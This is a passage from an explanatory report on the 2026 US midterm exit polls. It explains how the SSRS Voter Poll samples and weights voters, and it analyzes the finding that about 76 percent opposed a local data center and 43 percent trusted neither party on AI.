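# What the 2026 US midterm exit polls found about AI and local data centers

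## How do exit polls work, and why were voters asked about data centers in 2026?

On 3 November 2026 US voters elected a new Congress. In early results from CNN's exit poll, a survey of people who had voted, 76 percent opposed a data center in their own community, and 43 percent trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle artificial intelligence (AI). Because the ballot is secret, the official count gives only totals, and only a survey can show which groups voted for whom and what they thought about other matters. Only a few dozen places had a data center question on the ballot in 2026, so evidence of what the whole electorate thought about data centers has to come from surveys.

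### Data centers as a campaign issue

A data center is a building full of computers that stores data and runs online services. The arguments in 2026 were mostly about the large ones that companies build to train and run AI models. Their computers use electricity day and night and turn nearly all of it into heat, which many sites remove by evaporating water. The buildings also need land, sometimes with a power plant alongside. In Wilmington, Ohio, council members changed the zoning of roughly 546 rural acres, a little under a square mile, to allow data centers there (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). Another Ohio deal, in Ashville, covered two data centers and a gas plant. The Stratos project in Box Elder County, Utah, is among the largest proposals, at about 40,000 acres, with a speculated power draw of 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors (Brookings, *Why data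 centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

Desjardins and Anderson reported for PBS in August 2026, in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, that local critics complained of noise, falling property values, the drain on power and water, and higher utility bills. But President Trump said that if he were a mayor or governor, he would want a data center for the jobs and taxes. According to the same report, data centers do create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's advocates claim.

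Data centers became an election issue when other worries about AI mostly had not, and Brookings offers an explanation that seems right but incomplete. Technology firms decide how AI reaches the public, and voters who dislike the result have few ways to change it. But a data center needs local permits, so voters can lobby their council to block it. Data centers are also part of the debate over the cost of living, because many people blame them for their electricity bills. Candidates also noticed that opposition in national polls rose quickly over the same year.

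Desjardins and Anderson reported that by August a *Washington Post* analysis had found candidates in at least 45 states mentioning AI on their campaign websites, and that data centers took up the largest share of the AI policies they discussed. Democrats ran advertisements in Ohio, Texas and elsewhere against Republicans who had courted the industry. Governors of both parties who had welcomed data centers changed course. Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused construction in Texas, and Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, imposed new rules on it in Pennsylvania. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, wrote in a letter that data centers had become a "sleeper issue" for the whole election cycle and blamed the technology companies for the damage.

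Sources disagree about which party had turned further against data centers. Brookings, summarizing the *Post*'s work on candidates' online posts, describes Republicans as more negative. Clara Ence Morse, one of the reporters who did that work, told PBS that Democrats had led the push to regulate or ban data centers and that Republicans had become more negative than positive only in the previous few weeks. Morse's account is probably more reliable because Morse is closer to the data. Morse also said that neither party had yet settled on a position on AI, so nobody could predict a politician's view from how liberal or conservative the politician was, unlike on abortion or immigration. That is a good reason for pollsters to ask voters directly, since they can't infer much about a voter's view from the candidate the voter chose.

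CBS News (2026) reported that the Democrats had regained control of Congress. On the morning of 4 November, ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed them with 54 Senate seats, a gain of seven, and the Republicans with 44. Control required 51 seats, and two were still undecided.

### One survey under several names

CBS ran the first national exit poll in 1972, according to the Pew Research Center, and the other television networks followed with their own. Rising costs led them to pool their efforts from 1989. For decades, interviewers stood outside a sample of polling places and handed questionnaires to people coming out.

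Early and postal voting undermined that method, since interviewers at polling places miss people who vote by mail. In 2018 the Associated Press (AP), the news agency whose race calls much of the press relies on, stopped using the traditional exit poll after its results had looked inaccurate or out of step with the electorate in several elections. *Associated Press Stopped Using Exit Polls. Here's Why* (Kelleher, 2018) describes the replacement, VoteCast, a telephone and online survey that started four days before Election Day. The country then had two competing surveys of voters, VoteCast and one that the firm Edison Research ran for the networks' pool.

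In 2025, the survey firm SSRS set up the Voter Poll, which combines interviews at polling places with a large survey in the days before the election. According to Agiesta's *What to know about exit polls and how they’ve changed*, this was the first time since 2016 that CNN, ABC, CBS, Fox News, NBC and AP had worked together on such research. The 2025 poll covered California, New Jersey, New York City and Virginia, and CNN published it as "CNN's Exit Poll".

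SSRS (2026) lists ABC News, AP, CBS News, CNN, Fox News Media, MS NOW and NBC News as partners in a single 2026 Voter Poll for all 50 states, with the BBC and the *Wall Street Journal* also reporting it. **The CNN, NBC and CBS polls and the AP Voter Poll are therefore the same survey**, which each outlet published under its own name. A CBS figure that agrees with a CNN figure does not confirm it, because both come from the same respondents. Where the figures differ, the likely reasons are the hour of publication, rounding, or a different choice of subgroup.

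WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026), an AP article that the radio station carried, describes the plan for 2026. SSRS would interview about 75,000 voters across all 50 states between 22 October and 3 November, and about 25,000 more at polling places in 15 states with contests of particular interest, including Ohio, Texas, Pennsylvania and Georgia. If those numbers held, only a quarter of the interviews took place at polling places. The other 35 states had no polling-place interviews, so their Election Day voters are in the results only through the advance survey.

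The published national tables include about 20,000 fewer respondents than planned. ABC News shows about 79,500 respondents on most questions, which fits AP's description of "about 80,000 voters". Some of the missing 20,000 may be registered voters who were interviewed but did not vote, and the polling-place interviews may have been used mainly for results in the states where they took place.

### From an interview to a percentage

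SSRS (2025), the methods statement for the first Voter Poll, describes the procedure in detail, and AP's description of the 2026 survey is broadly the same.

Work at the polling places begins with a sample of precincts, the small districts that each vote at one location. SSRS gives every precinct a chance of selection in proportion to its Election Day turnout at the previous general election, then aims for about the same number of interviews in each. The two steps balance. Suppose $N$ people vote in person in a state, $N_i$ of them in precinct $i$, and SSRS picks $k$ precincts and interviews $m$ voters in each. Any one voter's chance of an interview is

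$$\frac{kN_i}{N}\times\frac{m}{N_i}=\frac{km}{N}$$

Voters have about the same chance of being interviewed whatever the size of their precinct, because a bigger precinct is more likely to have an interviewer outside but each of its voters is less likely to be approached. The balance is approximate because turnout differs from the last election's. In each place it covered this way in 2025, SSRS selected 30 precincts and aimed for at least 50 questionnaires per precinct.

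The interviewer at the polling place door approaches voters at a fixed interval, such as every fifth voter, to avoid favoring people who look friendly. Voters fill in a paper questionnaire. Some refuse, and SSRS later adjusts for the refusals using the sex, age and race that interviewers observed.

The advance survey has to reach everyone else. "Most Americans vote in advance," AP's David Scott told PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026). SSRS finds these respondents in several ways:

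- It draws a random sample from the voter files, the lists of registered voters, and contacts people by postcard, text message, email and telephone. In 2025 it deliberately drew more of the people whom survey panels tend to miss, such as strong Trump supporters, voters under 30 and those who had sat out the 2024 election.
- It uses its own standing panel, most of whose members joined after SSRS picked their home addresses at random.
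- It buys interviews from Verasight, a company whose panel mixes people recruited at random with people who came in through online advertising.

SSRS also matches the panel members to the voter file, so everyone in the advance survey is on record as a registered voter. It reviews anyone who fails an attention question, skips more than 30 percent of the questions or finishes in under a quarter of the average time, and removes those who fail two of these checks.

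Because not all registered voters vote, SSRS recontacts respondents who had not yet confirmed a vote, starting the evening before Election Day, and asks whether they voted, how, and for whom. Respondents it cannot reach stay in the data with an estimated probability of having voted.

SSRS then weights the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the electorate. If voters under 30 are 12 percent of the electorate but 6 percent of the sample, each respondent under 30 counts double. SSRS first weights its randomly chosen advance respondents to match registered voters on age, sex, race, education, region, party registration, past turnout and past vote. It then adds the Verasight interviews and weights the combined sample to the same targets. If the two groups still differ noticeably on other questions, it adjusts the combined sample so that its answers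 are closer to those of the randomly chosen respondents. Finally, it combines the advance and polling-place interviews, weighting mail, early and Election Day voters to match its best estimate of each group's share of the electorate.

That estimate changes during the day as interviewers at the sampled precincts report turnout and SSRS adjusts its model of who is voting. *Modeling the 2025 Electorate and Weighting a Multimode Voter Poll*, SSRS's review of its own 2025 work, found that these reports had correctly shown an electorate more Democratic than the model expected, and that the adjustment made the figures at poll close more accurate, especially in New Jersey. The starting model still mattered. One built on the 2017 electorate did better than one built on the 2021 electorate, but pollsters have to choose before they know which past election the new one will resemble.

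The part of this design most open to question is probably its reliance on Verasight. Verasight (2026) reports contributing 52,414 interviews in the 11 days before the election, equal to about 70 percent of the 75,000 advance interviews planned, compared with 55 percent in SSRS's 2025 targets. Verasight describes its method as "proprietary probability sampling", while AP says some of the panel's participants "are not selected randomly". The company reports that its 2025 interviews missed the actual outcomes by 1.5 percentage points on average and 2.6 at most. It sells surveys and has a reason to advertise good results, but these errors are small and the figures can be checked.

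They are also about vote choice, where SSRS can weight on past votes and the election results show the true answer. No official count shows what share of voters nationally oppose a local data center. People who sign up for online panels might feel differently about technology from people of the same age, education and politics who do not, and weighting on those traits would not remove the difference. We can only guess whether such a difference exists and in which direction, but the comparison with the randomly chosen respondents should reveal a large one.

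### The margin of error

The margin of error measures how far a survey's figure may stray from the truth merely because the survey reached some voters and missed others. For a percentage, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, it is

$$\text{margin}=1.96\sqrt{D\times\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of respondents who gave a particular answer, and $n$ is the number of people who answered. $D$ is the design effect, which accounts for weighting and clustering. It would equal 1 if the pollster had picked voters at random and counted them all equally.

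Weighting raises $D$ because a sample that counts some people three times and others a third of a time gives less information than an equally weighted sample of the same size. The usual approximation is statistician Leslie Kish's formula, $n\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$. It equals 1 when all the weights are equal. In an unrelated survey, Wave Polling and Research's *August 7–11, 2026 Poll of U.S. Registered Voters* (2026), the design effect was 1.45, so its 1,591 respondents gave the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,591 / 1.45 = 1,097, with a margin of error of 2.96 points on a 50 percent answer.

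Clustering raises $D$ because neighbors tend to give similar answers, so fifty voters from one precinct tell a pollster less about a state than fifty scattered across it. The standard adjustment is $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of interviews per precinct and $\rho$ measures how similar answers are within a precinct. Even a low $\rho$ of 0.02 nearly doubles $D$ when $m$ is 50. For questions about data centers, $\rho$ could well be higher than for most others, since a proposed site affects a whole neighborhood. However, only the polling-place interviews are clustered.

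In 2025 SSRS expected a design effect of 1.75 in the three places where it used both kinds of interview. It expected 1.50 in California, where it did not interview at polling places because so few Californians vote in person on Election Day. The lower figure for California is consistent with clustering raising the design effect elsewhere.

Now take CNN's 76 percent. ABC News' tables show that some questions, such as those on union membership and children at home, went to only about half the sample, or 39,400 people. To be cautious, suppose the data center question was one of those, and use the 2025 design effect of 1.75:

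$$1.96\sqrt{1.75\times\frac{0.76\times0.24}{39{,}400}}\approx 0.0056$$

That is a margin of about 0.6 percentage points. With the full 79,500 respondents, it would be 0.4. The national design effect may be larger than the 2025 one, because a survey that interviews a far larger share of people in some states than in others needs more uneven weights. Doubling the design effect would raise the margin to 0.8. For 1,000 voters in a single state, however, the same calculation gives a margin of 3.5 points, so a gap of two or three points between two such groups may well be due to chance.

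Sampling error is the smallest concern with the national figure. The margin-of-error formula doesn't account for people who refuse to answer, people the survey never reaches, or the effect of the wording and order of the questions. It also assumes random selection, which the Verasight interviews only partly meet, and SSRS acknowledges that statisticians have no agreed way to calculate a margin for a mixed sample like this one. A figure of 76 percent could therefore be off by several points even with a margin of error well below one point.

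### Early figures and final figures

AP scheduled the first results for 5 p.m. Eastern time on Election Day, when polling places were still open across the country. Those results come from the advance interviews, the precinct responses received so far, and an estimate of who is turning out. After election officials count the votes, SSRS weights the survey again so that its split between candidates matches the actual vote. In 2025, Edwards-Levy cautioned in *CNN exit polls* that exit polls are "estimates, rather than precise measurements", and that this is especially true of the earliest numbers, before that adjustment.

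The last step can change the reported share of voters who oppose a local data center even when nobody has changed their mind. For example, suppose an early sample has 1,000 respondents, 500 who voted Democratic and 500 who voted Republican, leaving minor parties aside. If 90 percent of the Democratic voters and 60 percent of the Republican voters oppose a local data center (both figures are invented), there are 450 + 300 = 750 opponents, or 75 percent of the sample.

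The count then shows that Democrats won 55 percent of the vote, close to the two-party House split that ABC News' tables imply. SSRS would multiply the weight of each Democratic voter by 55/50, or 1.1, and of each Republican voter by 45/50, or 0.9. The weighted number of opponents is now 450 × 1.1 + 300 × 0.9 = 495 + 270 = 765, so the published figure rises from 75 to 76.5 percent.

| | Early sample | After weighting to the vote |
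|---|---|---|
| Democratic voters | 500 | 550 |
| Republican voters | 500 | 450 |
| Opponents of a local data center | 750 | 765 |
| Local opposition | 75% | 76.5% |

The change equals the shift in the vote share (5 points) times the gap in opposition between the two parties' voters (30 points, or 0.30), which gives 1.5 points. If the early sample had leaned too Democratic, the figure would have fallen by the same rule. The final weighting does not change an answer that both parties' voters give equally often, so it corrects only errors connected with the vote. If people who were angry about data centers were more willing to fill in a questionnaire, in both parties alike, matching the sample to the election result would not correct the resulting error.

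CBS noted at the top of its election-night page that results would keep updating through the night (CBS News, 2026). Two news stories could therefore report figures a point apart for the same exit poll question without either being wrong.

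## What did the exit polls find about data centers in voters' own communities?

About three in four voters in the 2026 midterms opposed a data center in their own community. CNN reported 76 percent in its early results. Lundry, who ran an online tracker of the local data center votes, reported the same percentage from NBC's and CBS's exit polls and "about three-quarters" from the AP Voter Poll.

### The question and the answers

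CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (6 November 2026) describes voters as opposing having a data center "built in their community" and as resisting a new one "in their area". These are a journalist's descriptions, and the questionnaire may have been worded differently. Both refer to new construction near the respondent, not to a particular project with a known size, tax payment or source of power.

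"Community" can mean a few streets, a town or a whole county. The 76 percent includes rural voters who might have pictured a site ten miles away and suburban voters who might have pictured the field behind their house.

Probably 24 percent of voters favored a data center in their community, and the share can't have been higher. ABC News' tables for the same survey count about 1,400 fewer respondents on family income than on age, so the percentages evidently exclude people who skip a question. The tables also have no "don't know" row for questions such as union membership. If voters could only favor or oppose a data center, everyone who did not oppose one favored it, but if the questionnaire offered a third answer, support was below 24 percent. Either way, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one.

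Including a neutral option can noticeably change the reported share of people opposed. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reports that in a July 2026 survey, 63 percent were opposed, 27 percent were in favor and 10 percent were neutral. Excluding neutral responses, 70 percent (63 / 90) were opposed.

### From the early figure to the later ones

CNN published its early figure of 76 percent before SSRS could weight the responses to the vote count. The next morning, CBS still warned readers in its account of how the Democrats won that percentages might have changed since publication. But the NBC and CBS figures that Lundry collected by 8 November were also 76 percent. Since the early and later figures round to the same number, the later weighting changed this result by less than one point.

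That is about what one would expect from the gap between the parties. According to Lundry, CBS found that 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans were opposed. If each party's voters differed as much as Democrats and Republicans do, the gap would be 25 points, and a four-point shift in the vote shares would change the national figure by one point. The real gap is probably smaller, since independents voted for both parties.

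The CBS numbers also fit the party shares that ABC was showing on the morning of 4 November, when Democrats made up 34 percent of voters and Republicans and independents 33 percent each:

$$0.34\times 87+0.33\times 78+0.33\times 62\approx 75.8$$

Combining one network's breakdown of opposition with another's breakdown of the electorate gives 76 percent, as expected if both come from the same interviews.

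### How much the matching figures prove

All these outlets published the same SSRS survey, and they probably used the same question, because the networks prepare the questionnaire together, according to the SSRS methods statement for 2025. Under the same statement, each network may put its own name in front of "Voter Poll", so it is easy to mistake one survey for several. Lundry's article, for instance, lists "three Election Day voter surveys" among its evidence.

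The outlets have disclosed the arrangement, though a reader could easily miss it. CNN credited SSRS in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* (2025), which the Missouri outlet News-Press NOW republished. CBS News (2025) named all the news organizations behind its exit polls. AP also credited SSRS in WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025).

AP's "about three-quarters" is almost certainly the same 76 percent, rounded in AP's usual style. In its 2025 article, AP similarly wrote that "about 7 in 10" New Jersey voters called property taxes a major problem. For 2026, NBC reported that 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote, and AP reported about 1 in 4.

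The agreement between outlets makes it unlikely that CNN misreported the number, and it shows that the figure lasted beyond election night. But if the survey reached too many opponents or the question pushed people toward opposing, every outlet's figure would be wrong by about the same amount.

We can work out how bad the first of these problems would have to be. Suppose that, even after weighting, opponents of a local data center were $r$ times as likely as supporters to take part in the survey. The true share of opponents would then be

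$$\frac{0.76/r}{0.76/r+0.24}$$

| How much likelier opponents were to take part | True local opposition |
|---|---|
| Equally likely ($r=1$) | 76% |
| 1.2 times | 73% |
| 1.5 times | 68% |
| 2 times | 61% |
| 3.2 times | 50% |

If voters were in fact evenly split, opponents would need to be more than three times as likely as supporters to respond to produce this result. That is hard to believe for a general election survey. SSRS contacts people under the name "State Opinion Survey", so the invitation doesn't particularly attract those who are angry about data centers. It is easier to believe that opponents were 1.2 times as likely to respond, for example if people who distrust big companies are also keener to give their opinions. True opposition would then be three or four points lower than the poll found. Supporters could also have been keener to respond, in which case true opposition would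 be above 76 percent.

Separate confirmation has to come from other pollsters, who also found clear majorities against local data centers, though none as large as 76 percent. Emerson's figure was 63 percent. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports a Gallup survey from early March in which 71 percent opposed a data center in their area. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found 61 percent opposed among adult citizens in June and July. These surveys came months earlier and did not all cover the same population, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 76 percent figure.

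### Results in the states

CBS found big majorities against a local data center in every Senate battleground, the states with the closest or most important Senate races. According to Lundry, the AP Voter Poll found majorities opposed both in states that usually vote Republican and in states that usually vote Democratic. CBS's finding is more specific because it covers each battleground separately. AP's could describe each group of states as a whole, in which case some individual states might not have had a majority opposed.

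Even so, a state with a majority in favor would be surprising. Nationally, 62 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center, so even a state made up entirely of Republicans with views typical of their party would oppose one by a wide margin. Opposition could fall below half only where people thought quite differently from others in their party, perhaps because data centers already employed many of them or paid much of the local tax bill. CBS's result rules out opposition below half in the battlegrounds.

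The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how far apart red and blue states should be. Take two invented states, and assume that each party's members hold the same views there as they do nationally:

| | Republican-leaning state | Democratic-leaning state |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 25% |
| Independents | 30% | 30% |
| Democrats | 25% | 45% |
| Expected local opposition | 73% | 78% |

A 20-point difference between two states in each party's share of the voters changes local opposition by only five points. A much larger gap in opposition would need another explanation, such as electricity prices or a fight over a particular site.

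The survey could easily miss a five-point gap between two individual states. Its roughly 80,000 respondents come to an average of 1,600 per state, with fewer in some. SSRS's 2025 statement gives a margin of error of 3.6 points for a result near 75 percent among 1,000 voters, and 2.5 points among 2,000. The margin on the difference between two states is larger, because both figures can be off. For two samples of the same size it is the single-state margin times the square root of two:

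$$\sqrt{2}\times 3.6\approx 5.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{2}\times 2.5\approx 3.5$$

With 1,000 respondents in each state, a five-point gap between two states could be due to chance. A large majority in a single state is much less likely to be. Even with only 500 respondents, a result near 75 percent has a margin of error of 5 points, so it would still be far above half.

CBS singled out Ohio in its first page of exit poll results on election night, reporting that voters there who opposed a local data center backed Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who unseated Senator Jon Husted. The issue may have helped Brown, but this result doesn't show that it did. A big majority of Ohio voters opposed data centers, so opponents would probably have favored the winner whether or not the issue affected their votes. Brown won by about five points. If opponents were three-quarters of Ohio's voters and had split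 evenly, the remaining quarter, who wanted or accepted a data center, would have had to back Brown by 20 points to produce that margin. This seems unlikely for a candidate whose campaign attacked Husted over data centers.

### What the 76 percent does not measure

This figure combines voters who slightly oppose a nearby data center with those who strongly oppose one. In Gallup's March survey, 48 percent of Americans strongly opposed an AI data center in their area and 23 percent somewhat opposed one, so about two-thirds of opponents felt strongly. If the same proportion held among opponents in the midterm electorate, about 51 percent of all midterm voters were strongly opposed. That is a rough guess, because Gallup surveyed adults in general, eight months before the election. Strong opposition also does not show that someone voted on the issue.

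Nor does the result show that three-quarters of voters were against data centers in general. Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers in three places, and Lundry reports the results:

| Where the data center would be | Opposed |
|---|---|
| The country as a whole | 40% |
| New Jersey | 52% |
| The voter's own town | 65% |

On the national question, support was also 40 percent. Since 65 percent of these voters opposed a data center in their own town and 40 percent opposed data centers nationally, at least 25 percent opposed only the local one. A gap of that size in the exit poll would mean that only about half of midterm voters opposed data centers across the country. New Jersey may not be typical, but the gap is large enough that "76 percent oppose data centers" is a bad summary of the exit poll's finding.

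People oppose local data centers partly because they don't want large industrial buildings nearby, but that probably isn't the only reason. In the same Gallup survey, according to the Washington Examiner, opposition to local data centers was far greater than opposition to nuclear power plants. If people disliked all big facilities equally, nuclear plants should face at least as much opposition.

Views of AI are distinct from views of local data centers, and polls can make the two look more closely connected than they are. In Emerson College Polling's July survey, 63 percent of voters opposed a data center in or near their community, and 63 percent were more concerned than excited about AI. These could be exactly the same people, or the overlap could be as small as 26 percent of voters (63 + 63 − 100).

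Changes over time are more informative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent in the four months to July, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. If people opposed data centers mainly because they wanted tighter control of AI, both numbers should have risen. Other concerns about AI, such as fear of losing a job to it, could have grown without affecting the answer about regulation. Still, the result suggests that opposition rose more because of the data centers themselves than because people changed their minds about AI.

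## Which voters opposed a local data center?

In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center. Majorities in urban, suburban and rural areas also opposed one, according to Lundry.

Sampling error is too small to explain the 62 percent majority of Republicans who opposed a local data center. Republicans were a third of the electorate, so about 13,000 of them answered the question even if SSRS asked only half its sample. Assuming the same design effect as in 2025, the margin of error for Republicans is about 1.1 points.

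### Who made up the opposition

The party figures give the share of each party that opposed a data center. The makeup of the opposition also depends on the size of each party. By ABC News' count of each party's voters, about 34 × 0.87 = 29.6 of every 100 voters were Democrats who opposed a local data center. The same calculation for the other two groups gives the rest of this table:

| | Share of all voters | Opposed | Opponents per 100 voters | Share of opponents | Share of everyone else |
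|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 34% | 87% | 29.6 | 39% | 18% |
| Independents | 33% | 78% | 25.7 | 34% | 30% |
| Republicans | 33% | 62% | 20.5 | 27% | 52% |
| All voters | 100% | 76% | 75.8 | 100% | 100% |

Republicans were therefore about 27 percent of the opposition:

$$\frac{0.33\times 62}{75.8}\approx 0.27$$

Republicans made up a little over a quarter of the voters who opposed a local data center and about half of those who did not.

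Many independents usually side with one party, and counting them with that party raises the Republican share of opponents. In ABC's tables, 48 percent of voters were Democrats or leaned Democratic, 44 percent were Republicans or leaned Republican, and 8 percent leaned toward neither party. If Republican leaners opposed data centers as often as other Republicans did, the two groups together made up about 36 percent of opponents (0.44 × 62 / 75.8). The share would be higher if the leaners opposed them more often, which they may well have done, since independents as a whole did.

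### How opponents voted

CBS News reported that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. It also reported that most Republicans opposed one and that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates. These findings are consistent because Republicans were outnumbered among the opponents.

ABC's tables show how big the Democratic lead among opponents should have been if the issue had no effect at all. Democratic House candidates won 98 percent of Democrats, 56 percent of independents and 6 percent of Republicans. Suppose that opponents in each group voted just like the rest of their group. The Democratic share among opponents would be

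$$\frac{29.6\times 0.98+25.7\times 0.56+20.5\times 0.06}{75.8}\approx 0.59$$

By the same method, Republican candidates would get 39 percent of opponents' votes. Among everyone else the result would roughly reverse, with Republicans ahead by 60 to 38. CBS wrote that the opposition "benefited Democratic candidates", and perhaps it did, but a Democratic majority among opponents isn't evidence of that, because it would have appeared even if the opposition had not helped them.

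Under the same assumption, roughly 83 percent of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate would have opposed a local data center, compared with roughly 67 percent of those who voted for a Republican.

A weaker but safer result requires no assumption about how opinions on data centers were related to votes. Of every 100 Republicans, 62 opposed a local data center and 93 voted for a Republican House candidate, so at least 55 did both (62 + 93 − 100). Of every 100 independents, 78 opposed one and 39 voted Republican, so at least 17 did both. As a share of all voters, these minimums add up to about 24 in 100. Republican House candidates won about 44 of every 100 votes, so **more than half of the people who voted Republican for the House opposed a data center in their own community**.

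### City, suburb and countryside

Lundry reports only that a majority in each type of area was opposed, so the levels of opposition in the three could have been close together or 20 points apart. City voters lean Democratic, so party alone would make them the most opposed. But developers need large tracts of land and have been looking for them deeper in rural America, so rural voters may have had more reason to picture a real site.

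In *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, Levy (2026) describes conservative farming and ranching communities on the same side as left-leaning environmental groups. Both worry about drought, pollution where food is grown, and the loss of farmland. One example is Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building in New Mexico near the Mexican border. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged the state's approval of water wells for the complex. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family who was running for county commission as a Republican, said local farmers and ranchers were worried about their water rights.

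Local alliances like this one show how rural Republicans and urban Democrats could give a pollster the same answer, but not how common such alliances are.

Building trades unions, however, support data centers. Their members work on many of the projects, and Levy reports that they often come to packed council meetings to answer residents' complaints. This divides the Democrats' usual supporters, since union households favored Democratic House candidates by 59 to 39 percent in ABC's tables. But the building trades' support can't have changed the national figure much, because union households were only 15 percent of voters and most union members work outside construction.

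### Sex, age, education and income

Lundry gives the CBS figures by party and type of area. For other groups, ABC's tables make it possible to estimate how much opposition would differ between them if it depended only on party.

About 26 percent of men and 42 percent of women were Democrats. If the men and women in each party had opposed a local data center at that party's national rate, 75 percent of men and 77 percent of women would have been opposed. The gap is small because many of the men who weren't Democrats were independents, who were fairly strongly opposed.

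Age would matter slightly more. If leaners share their party's views, the same method puts opposition at about 78 percent among voters under 45 and 74 percent among older voters.

Estimates for education and income must use House vote in place of party. By the vote-based estimate above, 83 percent of Democratic voters and 67 percent of Republican voters opposed a local data center, a gap of 16 points. College graduates were 15 points more likely than other voters to choose a Democrat, and that difference alone would make them two or three points more opposed. Income would make almost no difference, because Democrats won 56 percent of voters with family incomes under $50,000 and 54 percent of those with $100,000 or more.

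These are baselines to compare with actual survey breakdowns, which could show larger gaps. For example, if a survey found women 10 points more opposed than men, party would explain only about two of those points.

### The party gap in other surveys

Other 2026 surveys also found Democrats more opposed than Republicans, but they asked about different distances and divided respondents in different ways.

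| Survey | Where the data center would be | Opposed, Democratic side | Opposed, Republican side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, July | Within 3 miles of home | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 points |
| University of Massachusetts, August | Own community | 76% (Democrats) | 52% (Republicans) | 24 points |
| CNBC, October | Within 10 miles of home | 80% (Democrats) | 40% (MAGA supporters) | 40 points |
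| CBS exit poll, November | Own community | 87% (Democrats) | 62% (Republicans) | 25 points |

The University of Massachusetts (UMass) survey is the easiest to compare with the exit poll because it also asked about the respondent's community and divided people by party. Its researchers published the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Overall opposition was 65 percent, 11 points lower than in the exit poll. Democrats, Republicans and independents were each 10 or 11 points less opposed, so the gap between the parties was almost identical. In the UMass survey 67 percent of independents were opposed, and in both surveys independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

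However, UMass interviewed only 1,000 adults. If a third of them were Republicans, the margin of error on the Republican figure is at least 5 points, so the true share could easily be a little under half rather than 52 percent. The survey supports the exit poll on the size of the gap, but it is weak evidence that most Republicans were opposed.

CNBC's 40-point gap looks much wider mainly because it compares all Democrats with only the Trump loyalists on the Republican side. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes results showing that 29 percent of MAGA supporters favored a data center within 10 miles of home and 40 percent opposed one, while 24 percent of all Republicans and Republican leaners were in favor. MAGA supporters made up a little over half of that larger group in ABC's tables, so support among the others was probably about 18 percent.

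CNBC's national total also gives a rough idea of how many Republicans were opposed. Overall, 63 percent of voters opposed a nearby data center. Suppose that the parties and their leaners were the same size as in the exit poll and that people in the middle matched the national average. If $R$ is the percentage of Republicans and leaners who were opposed, then

$$0.48\times 80+0.08\times 63+0.44R=63$$

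which gives an $R$ of about 45. That is less than half, but nearly twice the 24 percent in favor. The remaining Republicans, about 31 percent, took neither side. Among those who did take one, about 65 percent were opposed, which is close to the exit poll's 62 percent.

Whether "most Republicans" opposed a local data center depends partly on whether they had to choose a side. In both polls, more Republicans opposed one than supported one, but many in CNBC's poll had no firm view. Democrats were much more likely to take a side. Only 4 percent wanted a data center nearby, and 16 percent took neither side.

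The Politico figures, from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, come from the earliest of these surveys and show the lowest opposition on both sides. Only a third of Trump's 2024 voters opposed a data center within three miles of home. The 20-point gap between Harris and Trump voters is the smallest in the table, but the relative difference is larger than in the exit poll. Harris voters were 1.6 times as likely as Trump voters to be opposed, while Democrats in the exit poll were 1.4 times as likely as Republicans. A large relative difference can produce a modest gap in points when overall opposition is low.

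### Bipartisan or polarizing?

Journalists and researchers have described these results in nearly opposite terms. The UMass researchers call the opposition "bipartisan". In September, PBS News reported an Associated Press-NORC poll on AI's environmental impact under the headline *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). But two months earlier, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) said that attitudes had become "increasingly sour and politically polarized" in six months.

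The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Long and Blaeser reported that opposition had grown among both Republicans and Democrats, but much faster among Democrats, which widened the gap between them. Reporters may call this trend bipartisan because opposition rose in both parties, or polarizing because the gap grew.

The public also came to associate each party with a side in the data center debate. In Politico's October poll, nearly half of Americans named Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38 percent in January, and 44 percent named Democrats as the party that would stop local development. *Poll* (2026), Governors' Wind Energy Coalition's repost of Politico's article, reports these figures. This could pull Republican voters toward their party's perceived position, but not all Republican politicians held it. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate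 in Michigan, supported a pause on data center construction in August.

"Bipartisan" is the better word for the exit poll result, because most Democrats and most Republicans were on the same side. The 25-point gap between them is also small compared with the gap in their House votes. In ABC's tables, 98 percent of Democrats and 6 percent of Republicans chose a Democratic House candidate, a difference of 92 points.

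"Unified" is too strong a word, though. Up to 38 percent of Republican voters would have disagreed with a Republican politician who opposed a local data center, while at most 13 percent of Democratic voters would have disagreed with a Democrat who did so.

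## Why did 43 percent of voters trust neither party to handle AI?

Most Democrats and most Republicans opposed a local data center, but in CNN's early exit poll results, 43 percent of voters trusted neither party to handle AI. The best explanation is probably that neither party had a clear, united position on AI, on top of a distrust of both parties that shows up on every issue. There is much less evidence that voters were reacting to the AI industry's political spending.

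### What the 43 percent includes

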